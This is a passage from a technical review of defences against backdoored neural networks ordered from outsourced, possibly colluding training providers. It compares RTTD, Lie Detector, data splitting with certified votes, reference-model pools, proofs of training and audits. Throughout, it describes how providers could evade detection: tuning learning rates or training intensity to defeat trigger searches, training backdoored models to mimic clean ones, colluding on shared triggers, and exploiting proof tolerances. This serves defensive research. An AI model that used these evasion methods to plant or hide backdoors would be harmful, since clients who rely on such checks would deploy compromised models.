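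variance of w = ησ² / (h × (2 − ηh))

With h and σ both equal to 1, the variance is about 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.053 at 0.1. Distances grow with the square root of the variance, so this tenfold increase in the learning rate puts honest models about 3.2 times as far apart. Longer training soon stops changing the spread, which at the lower rate is almost at its final value after a few hundred steps.

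### What the client's settings do to RTTD

Jia and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 in their main experiments on CIFAR-10. When they raised it to 0.1, the distances between clean models became large and varied widely, so RTTD could no longer identify the clean cluster accurately and detection got worse. They suspect that large steps can move a model from one valley to another, which would separate honest models even more than noise within a single valley does. Lowering the rate did not noticeably tighten the cluster, although under the simplified picture it should have.

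They consider this a minor limitation because the client chooses the learning rate, the lower rate also gave a more accurate model, and high rates usually come at the beginning of training, and a backdoor inserted then is likely to fade before training ends. This defence is reasonable if the rate only falls. But some schedules raise it again later, which could make RTTD unreliable near the end of training, when tampering is most dangerous.

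The length of the sub-runs mattered less than Jia and colleagues expected, even though chance differences can build up with every step. The distances between clean models hardly changed across sub-runs of 400, 800, 2,000 and 4,000 steps, or about one to ten epochs. The distances involving backdoored models spread out slightly more, which if anything should help the client. Within this range, a client can use long sub-runs to exchange weights with the providers less often. The result may not apply to the very beginning of training.

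### Providers that use a lower learning rate than the client ordered

A malicious provider can ignore the schedule, and the client can't observe this directly. Jia and colleagues tested malicious providers that trained with learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 while the honest ones used 0.01.

As noted earlier, providers that kept their weights close to the starting point misled a comparison of weights but not Zest or CKA. A backdoored model that has barely moved from the starting point is about as far from each clean model as that clean model has travelled. Clean models travel similar distances, so these values bunch together. Two backdoored models that have each moved by no more than 2 are at most 4 apart, whatever they have learned. At low learning rates, both kinds of distance therefore formed tight groups, and RTTD might mistake one of these groups for the clean cluster.

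With Zest, a learning rate of 0.001 made no clear difference. A rate of 0.0001 narrowed the spread of distances involving backdoored models, but the clean pairs still had the smallest spread. Jia and colleagues suggest that a model must move from a solution that suits only the ordered task to one that suits both tasks, however small its steps are. That may be right, but the safety margin shrank at the lowest rate, and the malicious providers in this test all had different backdoors.

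A weak backdoor can also leave a clear trace. For the Wasserstein attack, in which a second network generates the trigger, the distance to clean models was not strongly related to the ASR. It stayed well above the distance between clean models even when the backdoor worked no better than random guessing. Zest therefore seems to respond to the altered training as a whole, not just to how well the backdoor works, so RTTD might also flag an honest provider that had misread the schedule.

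Neural Cleanse, which examines one model at a time, performed worse when training was weak. It flags a class as suspicious if the class's trigger size is more than 2 median absolute deviations from the median, a distance called the anomaly index. Jia and colleagues lowered the learning rate on the poisoned examples only and trained ten backdoored models at each setting. The index fell with the rate, and Neural Cleanse missed half of the models when the rate for poisoned examples was a hundredth of the rate for clean ones.

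Comparing many models did not fix this weakness. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues kept RTTD's several providers but replaced the distance between models with the average size of the triggers that Neural Cleanse finds in each model. They then looked for outliers among 30 clean and 15 backdoored models. This version caught several attacks but missed backdoors trained at a lower learning rate, whose average trigger size was within the clean range. Lie Detector may have the same weakness, because its single-model part works much like Neural Cleanse.

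### Training intensity and the search for a trigger

The most detailed evidence on schedules and trigger searches comes from language models. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, published at the EMNLP conference in 2025, defines training intensity as how closely a model fits the poisoned data. The poisoning rate, learning rate and number of epochs together determine this intensity.

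The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a pre-trained language model, for two binary classification tasks: judging the sentiment of sentences (SST-2) and recognising hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. Moderate training used typical settings and stopped when the ASR reached 70 percent. Aggressive training used a higher learning rate and continued for 200 epochs. Conservative training used less poisoned data and a lower learning rate, and also stopped at an ASR of 70 percent.

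| Trigger and task | ASR, moderate | ASR, aggressive | ASR, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, SST-2 | 78% | 100% | 75% |
| Word, HSOL | 91% | 100% | 79% |
| Sentence, SST-2 | 90% | 100% | 74% |
| Sentence, HSOL | 98% | 100% | 91% |
| Structure, SST-2 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Structure, HSOL | 88% | 100% | 78% |

Accuracy on clean inputs was between 91 and 95 percent for all of these models, so a client could not tell the intensities apart by testing ordinary performance.

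Two of the three detectors tested, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradients to search for a trigger. The third is a meta-classifier, a program trained on 100 clean and backdoored models to recognise backdoors from statistics of their weights. Two tasks, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier's detection rate on HSOL fell from 100 percent to zero. Aggressive training was the bigger problem for DBS and the meta-classifier, and conservative training was the bigger problem for PICCOLO. Some of the remaining comparisons had little room for a decline, since PICCOLO already detected almost none of the moderately trained models on SST-2.

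*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* attributes the detection failures to the shape of the error around the trigger. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works. The error is low at that point but almost flat over a wide area around it, so gradients don't guide the search towards the trigger. After conservative training, gradients still lead towards the trigger, but the error there is about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector is unlikely to recognise it as a trigger.

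The figure of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the ASRs. In a task with two classes, an input on which the attack succeeds has a cross-entropy below 0.69. If the attack succeeds on 74 percent of inputs and the average is 5.0, the other 26 percent must average more than 17, so the model would have to be almost implausibly certain of the correct answer on those inputs. The plotted error may be on another scale or come from only a few inputs. The explanation could still be right, but the number is weak evidence for it.

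Lie Detector could have the same difficulty with an aggressively trained backdoor, even without collusion. If only the exact trigger works, a clean and a backdoored model respond the same way to all nearby patterns, so the CKA term guides the search no better than the output loss does. It is uncertain whether this happens with images, because pixels, unlike words, can change gradually.

Wang and colleagues report that Lie Detector's detection accuracy on ResNet-18 and CLIP improves with the number of epochs, but their preprint does not make clear which epochs it means. The phrase "training epochs" suggests the training of the models, while the remark that the method converges suggests the trigger search. If the epochs refer to model training, longer training made backdoors in these image models easier to find, whereas aggressive training had the opposite effect in most of the language experiments.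 If they refer to the search, the result has no bearing on the providers' training schedules.

Lie Detector's fine-tuning test has its own schedule. The client chooses how long and at what learning rate to fine-tune, and the verdict depends on both. The test flags a model only if fine-tuning lowers the recovered trigger's ASR by more than 20 percentage points, so it can't flag a model on which that ASR starts at 20 percent or less. All the backdoors in the table have ASRs well above 20 percent, but nobody seems to have tested whether brief fine-tuning weakens a backdoor trained for 200 epochs.

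RTTD should detect backdoors more easily after aggressive training, because it does not search for a trigger and aggressive training moves a model's weights much further from those of a clean model. Conservative training should make detection harder, although Zest still worked at lower learning rates in the tests by Jia and colleagues. The training schedule that best hides a backdoor therefore depends on the detection method, and a provider that tries to evade a trigger search may make its backdoor easier to detect with RTTD.

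### Adding the three kinds of sharing one at a time

No published study appears to have compared pairs of backdoored models that share only the poisoned data, pairs that also share their starting weights, and pairs that share the training schedule as well. The main text of the preprint by Wang and colleagues contains no such experiment, and the abstract of the conference version mentions only "independent" providers. Detection and false-positive rates for the three levels of sharing are therefore unknown, and predictions have to combine separate results, most of them from single models or clean ones.

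The client may already set most of what colluding providers need to have in common, leaving them to coordinate only the poisoned data. In RTTD, the client gives every provider the same starting weights and schedule, so malicious providers that share their poisoned data and otherwise follow the client's instructions have the same weights, schedule and poison. In Lie Detector, the client prescribes the schedule but not necessarily the starting weights.

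| What two backdoored models share | Likely effect on a comparison | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Similar answers on the trigger if the backdoor is strong; features may still differ | ASRs of single networks trained on the same poisoned images |
| Poisoned data and starting weights | More similar features, mainly if the start is pre-trained | Comparisons of clean networks |
| Poisoned data, starting weights and schedule | More similar ASRs and more similar distances from the start | Single language models trained at different intensities |

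Two models with the same strong backdoor hardly disagree on triggered inputs, so a common start or schedule has little left to hide in their answers. With weaker backdoors, it has more. If two models have ASRs of a and b, the share of triggered inputs on which only one of them gives the attacker's answer lies between

|a − b| and (1 − a) + (1 − b)

provided that a and b add up to at least 1.

For the word trigger on SST-2, the ASR is 100 percent with aggressive training and 75 percent with conservative training. If one provider trained aggressively and the other conservatively, their models would disagree on 25 percent of triggered inputs, which is enough for a comparison to detect. If both trained conservatively, the models could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, and would disagree on 37.5 percent if their failures were independent. Matching schedules could therefore increase the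 disagreement. The schedule affects how often the trigger fails, while the starting weights may affect which inputs it fails on. Clean networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model make similar mistakes, and if this also applies to triggered inputs, a common start would reduce the disagreement towards zero.

The effects on weight distance do not simply add up either. In the earlier calculation, tampering raised the distance between two models by less than 1 percent with separate starts and by 13 percent with a common pre-trained start. A difference in schedules that moved the weights equally far would have the same effect, so sharing a schedule removes a noticeable difference only if the models also have a common start. If an experiment added the shared schedule before the shared starting weights, the schedule might appear to have almost no effect, even though the final pair of models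 would be the same in either order.

For RTTD, the number of colluding providers matters more than what they share. Its collusion test used identical copies of one model, so it did not separate the kinds of sharing. But if colluders agreed on a lower learning rate than the client ordered, their models might end up closer to one another than honest models do. With eight colluders among 16 providers, the client could then reject the honest ones, as it would if the colluders returned identical copies. Jia and colleagues measured a narrower spread at the lowest learning rate, which makes this plausible, but they did not test it with shared backdoors.

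An experiment on the full sequence would also need pairs of clean models at every level, because a common start and schedule change the normal difference between clean models too. Otherwise, a higher CKA between two backdoored models might only reflect their common start. The experiment would have to be larger than those published so far. It would need about 62 independent pairs per level for each attack to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 90 to 70 percent at the 5 percent significance level. Wang and colleagues tested 20 backdoored models per attack on ResNet-18.

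## Distributing the training data and keeping the models different

The client specifies most of what the providers' models have in common, so it can also require the models to differ. The most direct way is to give each provider a different part of the training data. A poisoned example then reaches only the provider whose part contains it, and that provider's model and the others can still give different outputs on the trigger.

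No published work appears to propose or test this as a defence against colluding providers. In Lie Detector, both providers receive the same dataset, and neither the main text of the preprint nor the conference abstract by Wang and colleagues mentions dividing it. The closest theory comes from work on poisoned data, where a developer trains all the models itself and trusts that training.

### A vote among models trained on separate parts

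In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into k non-overlapping parts, train one classifier on each part, and answer every query by majority vote. A hash function, which is a fixed rule, assigns each example to a part based on the example's own content. For instance, it might add up an image's pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. If the developer instead assigned images by their position in a list, inserting one image could move all the later ones into different parts. With a hash function, inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

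Suppose the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. The worst a single changed vote can do is move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After q such changes, the winner is still ahead if

n₁ − q > n₂ + q, that is, if q < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

If the training data is split into 50 parts, 36 of the resulting models might classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a stop sign and 14 as a speed-limit sign. The gap is 22 votes, so q must be less than 11. Ten changed votes would leave the result at 26 to 24, while eleven would produce a tie at 25. An attacker who inserted ten examples or fewer therefore cannot have changed this answer, whatever those examples look like. An altered image counts twice, as one deletion and one insertion, because the hash function may send the altered version to a different part, so the same vote is safe against only five altered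 images.

Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. It applies to one input, and the developer can compute it without knowing the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee also requires that a model trained on an unchanged part of the data vote the same way every time, so the developer has to fix the random seeds. Separate companies with different hardware could meet this condition only approximately.

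### How much poison a vote can withstand

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Withstanding 500 insertions requires a gap of about 1,000 votes, and therefore at least 1,000 parts, so each model gets at most 60 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Digits are simple enough to learn from so few examples, but the photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder, so each model needs a larger part and there are fewer votes. Nine insertions is also a low limit, because ten poisoned images gave one trigger an ASR of 90 percent in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

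There may be little room for improvement. If a model needs n examples to be accurate, N examples can be split into at most N/n useful parts, and even a unanimous vote withstands fewer than N/(2n) changes. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), this is within a constant factor of the best any defence can do, provided the models learn from as little data as possible. This limit on all defences is a conjecture.

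Two variants let the training sets overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into k × d pieces and sends each piece to d of k × d training sets. With k = 50 and d = 2 there are 100 models, each still trained on about a fiftieth of the data, and a poisoned example can affect two of the 100 votes. This doubles the total amount of training. The other variant, bagging, draws every training set at random, so its guarantees hold only with a certain probability. If 50 models each train on 1,000 random draws from 50,000 images, ten of them poisoned, the chance that a model receives none of the ten is

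(1 − 10/50,000)^1,000 ≈ 82 percent

and about nine of the 50 models would contain some poison.

All of these votes rest on the assumption, stated in the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), that the poisoned examples are few compared with the whole dataset. If a client's dataset of 50,000 images contains 500 poisoned ones, a random division into 50 parts puts about ten into each, and practically no part stays clean. The certificate is then useless, but the division might still weaken the backdoor, since each model trains on about ten poisoned images instead of 500. For language models, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share, which would favour splitting. If the share matters more for images, splitting achieves nothing, because about one percent of each part is still poisoned.

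### Colluding providers in place of poisoned examples

Jia and colleagues rule out bagging and similar certified methods for outsourced training because a dishonest provider need not follow them. This objection is decisive if one provider trains all the models, but weaker if the client divides the data among different providers and counts the votes itself, because each provider then controls only the votes of the models it trained.

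If each of 50 parts goes to a different provider, a vote of 36 to 14 withstands ten dishonest providers, even if they collude and return whatever models they like. But few clients could find 50 providers. With five, each provider trains ten models, and the same vote withstands one dishonest provider (26 to 24 at worst) but not two. Even a unanimous vote withstands only two, which could reduce it to 30 to 20. Poisoned data reduces the same margin. At 26 to 24, one poisoned example in another provider's data could produce a tie.

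Cutting the training data into more parts than there are providers gives better protection against poisoned examples. With three providers and three parts, even a vote of 3 to 0 withstands only one change, so the certificate covers a single poisoned example. Extra parts don't improve protection against collusion, which depends on how many providers share the work. With two providers, no way of dividing the data protects against a dishonest one, because it holds half the votes.

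Each of the 50 models trains on a fiftieth of the data, so an epoch for all of them takes about as many steps as an epoch for one model on the full dataset. Lie Detector's client, by contrast, pays for two full training runs. The extra computation comes after training, when the client has to run all 50 models on every query.

A vote can protect the answer without exposing the backdoor, so the client may never learn that a provider cheated. But if ten of the 14 votes for "speed-limit sign" come from one provider's ten models, the client has good reason to examine that provider. The client would see this pattern only when someone showed the system an image with the trigger.

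### Dividing the data by its source

Lie Detector compares two models and takes no vote, so splitting the data helps it most if one of the models stays clean. A random split rarely keeps one clean. If ten poisoned images fall at random into two halves, the chance that all ten land in the same half is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 0.2 percent. A client that knows where its images came from can do better by sending all of a supplier's images to the same provider, so that a poisoned batch from one supplier reaches only one provider.

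Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, tested a similar idea. They trained one model for each contributor to a dataset, using that contributor's images and labels together with everyone else's images without their labels. A trigger and its false label therefore appear together only in the training data of one model. A vote, which may give some models more weight than others, then combines the answers. The table compares this with an ordinary model trained on everything:

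| Dataset | Ordinary model: accuracy on clean / triggered images | One model per contributor: accuracy on clean / triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% / 9.8% | 97.6% / 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% / 12.3% | 93.4% / 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 93.5% / 0.5% | 98.1% / 97.6% |

The triggers had almost no effect on the vote, but the experiment doesn't measure how much splitting the data reduces accuracy. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 percentage points on MNIST but rose on the other two datasets, probably because the method that learns from unlabelled images is stronger than the one used to train the ordinary model. Levine and Feizi also have a version that shares the images and divides only the labels, but its certificate covers only attacks that change labels, and most backdoors change the images as well.

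The contributors in this experiment supplied data but took no part in training, so the results support dividing data by source when the client fears a dishonest supplier. The results do not cover dishonest providers, whom Dawson and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

### Providers that poison their own parts

Splitting the client's data doesn't stop providers from agreeing on a trigger and adding it to their own parts. They probably don't need the same images, as long as each has enough. The same danger exists in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and a server merges the results, because several participants can coordinate the triggers they put into their local data.

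If the two providers colluded, both of Lie Detector's models would then give the attacker's answer on triggered inputs, just as if they had been trained on one poisoned dataset. Training on different clean data might leave other differences in the models' features, which could lower CKA on triggered inputs and help the search. But different clean data could also lower CKA between clean models, so the client might not be able to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

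Dividing the data therefore mainly helps against common causes. It helps against collusion only when combined with voting, and only if the honest providers hold enough of the votes.

### More false alarms and lower accuracy

The "theorem" behind Lie Detector allows the two models to have different architectures or even different objectives, but it assumes that they were trained on the same dataset. Training them on different data would probably add to the false alarms that the trigger search of Wang and colleagues already produces, so the fine-tuning test would have more of them to rule out.

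That test could also become less reliable. It fine-tunes each model on a tenth of the client's whole dataset, which would now include images from the other provider's part. Fine-tuning might remove an ordinary weakness caused only by a model seeing too few examples, and the drop in ASR would make that weakness look like a planted backdoor. The client could reduce this risk by fine-tuning each model only on images from its provider's part.

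RTTD depends even more on matched data, because it recognises honest providers by how closely their models agree. A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a model has a single weight and learns the average of its examples, which have a standard deviation of 1. The averages of two separate parts with n examples each typically differ by

√(2/n)

The normal difference is about 0.009 between two halves of a dataset of 50,000 examples, and about 0.045 between two parts of 1,000 examples each. If a dishonest provider replaces one percent of its examples with others that lie 3 units from the average, its result shifts by 0.03. That is more than three times the normal difference between the halves, but less than the normal difference between the small parts, so the tampering would not stand out with the small parts. A lower learning rate would not help, since the two models converge to different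 values. Real networks are far more complicated, and there seem to be no measurements of Zest distances or false alarms for honest providers with different data.

Accuracy also falls, because each model learns from fewer examples. A vote can recover some of the lost accuracy by averaging out the models' separate errors, but a client that uses Lie Detector normally deploys only one of the two models, which has the full loss. Dividing the data by source can reduce accuracy further if, for example, one supplier photographed hardly any stop signs.

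A client with many providers could avoid part of the conflict by forming two groups and giving each group half of the data. All providers in a group would receive the same data, starting weights and settings, so the client could run RTTD within each group and then compare the two finished models with Lie Detector. This would take about twelve clean providers, six in each group, and like any split, it would be vulnerable if enough providers in both groups colluded.

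### Other ways to keep the models different

The client can also vary other parts of its order, or choose its providers differently. Most of these measures suit Lie Detector better than RTTD:

| What the client varies | Lie Detector | RTTD |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Suitable | Incompatible, since a checked stretch needs a common start |
| Architecture | Possible, but clean models may differ more | Incompatible |
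| Learning rate and epochs | Possible, with an uncertain benefit | Likely to scatter the honest models |
| Number of providers | Helpful, at the price of one full training run each | Helpful, at the price of more short jobs |
| Owners and suppliers | Helpful | Helpful |

If the client draws separate random starting weights and sends one set to each provider, honest providers cannot accidentally start from the same pre-trained base model. This is probably the main benefit, because Frankle and colleagues found that sharing random weights alone did little to make larger networks end up similar after training. However, training from random weights needs a lot of data, and splitting the data leaves each provider with less. A client that needs pre-training can instead assign the providers base models of different origins.

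Different architectures respond differently to the same poisoned data only in some cases. Both Zest and CKA can compare models with different architectures. However, Wang and colleagues report their results for one architecture at a time, so the normal CKA score for two clean models with different architectures is unknown. RTTD cannot use different architectures because it needs models that start from the same weights, which networks of different shapes cannot do.

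Varying the schedule is easy, but a strong backdoor may work almost every time under any reasonable schedule, and the models would then still give the same output when the trigger is present. An honest provider with a less suitable learning rate will also return a less accurate model to the client.

Adding providers makes it less likely that all of them belong to the same conspiracy. Suppose that four of the 20 providers on a market collude and the client picks at random. The chance of picking only colluders is

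two providers: 4/20 × 3/19 ≈ 3.2 percent

three providers: 4/20 × 3/19 × 2/18 ≈ 0.35 percent

A third provider thus makes this nine times less likely. With Lie Detector, one honest provider among the three is enough to produce a disagreement on the trigger if the client compares all three pairs. RTTD needs far more honest providers, and they must be the majority if the others collude.

The calculation treats all 20 providers as separate companies. If several have the same owner or pass their jobs to the same subcontractor, a client that picks three may in effect be dealing with one. A client can ask each provider who owns it, who does the training, and which base models, datasets and software it uses. The question about software matters because Jia and colleagues exclude backdoors in the software and hardware of training systems from their threat model. If every provider used the same compromised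 library, RTTD might find nothing unusual in any of their models.

Choosing unrelated providers is the only measure in the table that leaves the training order unchanged, so an RTTD client can use it without giving up matched training. Independent ownership also helps deter sabotage. Dawson and colleagues consider sabotage by a training provider unrealistic, partly because it would ruin the provider's reputation. This deterrent is strongest when each provider has its own reputation to lose, and it works only if a client might discover the backdoor and trace it to the company responsible.

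## Trusted reference models, verified training and merging of suspect models

A client can rarely be sure that its providers are independent, even if it asks who owns them. Some defences depend less on this assurance. An authority can train its own reference models, and a provider can prove that it trained a model as the client ordered. A client that can't tell which of its models are clean can also merge them, so that their backdoors weaken one another.

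### A pool of trusted reference models

A client that could train a clean reference model would not need a provider, but a consumer protection authority can train reference models once and use them to test many providers. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test. The authority acts as a mystery shopper, posing as an ordinary customer and ordering a model only to check whether the provider adds a backdoor.

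The test looks for semantic backdoors, which respond to a certain kind of natural image instead of an added pattern. For example, a network that recognises horses and nine other classes might also label every picture of fruit as a horse. Such a model doesn't contain the small trigger that some detectors search for.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The authority chooses a dataset, an architecture and the training settings.
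2. On its own hardware, it trains 14 clean models, which differ only in their random seeds, and 14 poisoned ones. For each poisoned model, it adds an unrelated category of images to one class.
3. It gives each model a score, which is the median of the model's distances to the clean models in the pool.
4. It sets the threshold that best separates the scores of the clean models from those of the poisoned ones.
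5. It orders the same training from the provider without revealing who it is, and judges the returned model clean if the score is at or below the threshold.

The clean models serve the same purpose as the clean cluster in RTTD, but the authority knows they are clean, so it doesn't need a majority of honest providers or a second provider.

Berta and colleagues measure the separation between clean and poisoned models with Youden's J:

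J = share of poisoned models caught + share of clean models passed − 1

J is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With 14 models of each kind, a J of 0.86 means the test classified 26 of the 28 correctly.

### Distance measures and adversarial training

To compare two models, the authority runs the same images through both and takes their logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. For each image, it computes the cosine distance between the two lists of logits, with the same formula that Zest uses for signatures. It then takes the standard deviation of these distances over all images, which is large if the models agree on some images and disagree strongly on others. Berta and colleagues also tried four other distances, including one that only checks whether the predicted classes differ, and three other ways of combining the distances across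 images. Cosine distance with standard deviation was the most reliable combination overall.

The choice of images also matters. The authority can use ordinary test images or generate "inverted" images from the model it is examining. To make an inverted image, it takes an ordinary image of a class and searches for internal features that are very different from that image's but that the model still assigns to the same class. A second network then generates an image with those features. For a model that had learned to classify fruit and vegetables as horses, the inverted images for the class "horse" looked like fruit.

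The authority also decides what kind of training to order. The test worked best with adversarial training, which slightly changes each image in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. The table gives J for ResNet-18 with ordinary training and with adversarial training that changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

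| Images used for the comparison | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Adversarially changed test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Berta and colleagues do not explain why adversarial training helps. It may make honest models more alike by removing their accidental sensitivity to tiny details. With 28 models, the true J could be as low as 0.80 even if the result is perfect. On the same models, K-Arm, a detector that searches for small triggers, never scored above 0.36. Berta and colleagues' method did less well with ordinary training on a set of 100 faces, where J was 0.50 with test images and 0.07 with inverted ones.

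### Providers that know the test

Berta and colleagues also tested providers that knew the detection method and trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. The test set had 25 clean models and 25 poisoned ones, 15 of them from such providers. Even with an enlarged pool of 180 reference models, including examples of this attack, J was only 0.48 with ordinary test images. With inverted images it was 0.72, which corresponds to 43 correct judgements out of 50. With pools of 28 models, J was 0.39 with ordinary images and 0.68 with inverted ones.

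An authority that expects providers to adapt should therefore use inverted images, although ordinary test images separated the models perfectly when nobody was trying to evade the test. The researchers concede that a better attack might hide the backdoor more successfully.

### What the authority has to afford

According to Berta and colleagues, training the reference pool takes about a hundred times as much computation as training a single model. A rough calculation gives the same figure. The milder form of adversarial training changes each image in three small steps, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. One adversarial step therefore takes about as much as four ordinary ones, and training 28 models takes 28 × 4 = 112 times as much as training one ordinary model. The authority also needs experts to design the pool, and it has to pay the provider for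 the test order. It can reuse the pool for as long as the task stays secret.

Colluding providers can't influence the threshold, because none of them trained the reference models. Even if every provider planted the same backdoor, the authority would still compare each of their models with clean ones. But if providers shared information about their orders, they might notice that several of them had received an identical request for adversarial training on the same dataset and realize it was a test. They could then train the models for that order honestly. A pass also applies only to the test order, so the authority would have to train a new pool of reference models to check a client's order with different data.

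The test can also miss a backdoor if the authority's dataset already contains poisoned images. The authority's supposedly clean models then learn the same backdoor, so a provider's model that has it looks normal. The test can also flag a provider that only trained for fewer epochs to save money, though a customer would probably want to know that.

### Proof that the provider followed the order

Verified training checks the client's own order instead of a test order. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the provider keeps a log of the model's weights at intermediate points, together with the data and settings used between them. The client can then repeat any part of the training. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines it, the log is valid if every step satisfies

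distance between the logged result and the recomputed result ≤ ε

The tolerance ε allows for small differences between the results of honest machines. In the original proposal, the client recomputes only some of the steps, because recomputing all of them would take as much work as the training.

This is similar to RTTD, except that the client does the work of the additional providers. A client that lacks the hardware would have to pay another company to recompute the steps, and that company might collude with the provider. The tolerance, ε, creates another risk. If ε is 0.001 and a provider's updates all deviate by that amount in the same direction, the deviations could add up to 2 over 2,000 steps, although every step would pass. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later work found ways to produce false proofs with little computation, so a valid log is not yet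 strong evidence that a determined provider trained the model honestly.

Secure hardware can verify training with a signature instead of a repeated calculation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement that identifies the program and its input. If the client trusts the chip's manufacturer, the signature shows that the provider ran the requested training program on the requested data. This should take far less computation than a cryptographic proof, because the chip performs the training only once and in the ordinary way. But if all providers use the same type of chip, a flaw in it could let them all sign false statements.

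A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and the weights without revealing them. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the provider can then prove that it carried out every training step on the committed data and weights, and combine the proofs into one certificate. The client only has to check that the commitment matches the dataset it sent.

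Another kind of proof takes less computation and certifies that the finished model reaches a stated level of error on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed does not grow with the number of training steps. However, the proof offers little protection against backdoors, because the auditor would have to include the trigger among the inputs and the client doesn't know the trigger.

If a provider must prove every training step, collusion between providers hardly matters. Two providers that add the same poisoned images to the client's data may return matching models, but neither can prove that it trained on the client's data alone. The client can therefore check a single provider without comparing its model with any other. When ordering the model, the client must also fix the random seeds and the sequence of the examples, or the provider keeps some freedom that the proof doesn't cover.

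### The cost of proofs, and poisoned data

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and is orders of magnitude more complex.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving one step of LoRA training took 16.8 seconds with the smaller of two sets of added weights and 31.2 seconds with the larger. At that rate, one machine would need about 47 or 87 hours to prove 10,000 steps one after another. A laptop verified the final proof in only 0.18 seconds. The paper estimates that proofs for all of a model's weights would take about ten times as much work.

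*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, but it estimates total times by adding up operations measured separately on synthetic data, rather than by timing a complete training run. For now, a client that orders a large model can't expect a proof of the whole training at a reasonable price.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the provider followed the client's instructions. If the client's own dataset is poisoned or the base model it specifies has a backdoor, an honest provider returns a backdoored model with a valid certificate.

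Proofs can make it easier to search for poisoned data in a dataset that the provider supplies and wants to keep secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that dataset. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data, but they still need to know what to look for.

### Auditing only some of the steps

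Proofs would be more practical if the client needed them for only a few training steps and further honest training removed any backdoor the checks missed. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies this idea in a setting where many trainers take turns on a single model and the owner chooses one of them for each step. Malicious trainers insert a backdoor, and honest steps gradually remove it, which the researchers call absorption.

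The malicious trainers all work on the same backdoor, which is a form of collusion. The experiment had 100 trainers, half of them malicious, and the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | ASR | Accuracy on clean images | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trainer | 99.8% | 79.7% | 184.9 s |
| 100 trainers, no audits | 99.5% | 80.1% | 184.7 s |
| 100 trainers, 10% of steps audited | 7.2% | 80.1% | 192.5 s |

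Honest steps alone did almost nothing against the backdoor. According to the mathematical model that the researchers fitted to these experiments, this is because two malicious steps install the backdoor, which then stays effective through 27 honest steps. Disabling it would take 28 honest steps in a row, which almost never happens when half the trainers are malicious.

The audits lowered the chance of a successful malicious step mainly through their penalties. If an audit catches 90 percent of the malicious steps it examines, auditing a tenth of all steps lowers that chance only from 50 percent to 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 45.5 percent. But each time the owner catches a trainer, it also reduces that trainer's weight in the selection by 20 percent, so the malicious trainer gets fewer and fewer turns.

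Seddik and colleagues prove that the attack's chance of success falls to zero only if training continues indefinitely. With equal weights, each of the 100 trainers would get about 100 turns in 10,000 steps, so the owner would catch each malicious trainer about nine times at most. Nine penalties reduce a trainer's weight to 0.8⁹, or 13 percent, of its initial value, so the malicious half would still perform roughly 12 percent of the steps at the end. The low ASR in the experiment is encouraging, but the attack had not stopped.

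The researchers also simulated the audits, assuming a detection rate of 90 percent and the cost of an existing verification method instead of running a verifier. They assumed that malicious trainers don't know when training will end. Colluders who knew this could concentrate on the last steps. If the owner's dataset is poisoned, the honest steps maintain the backdoor instead of removing it.

### Averaging the weights of suspect models

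A client that already has several finished models can combine them without finding out which are backdoored. The simplest way is weight averaging:

merged weight = (weight in model 1 + weight in model 2) / 2

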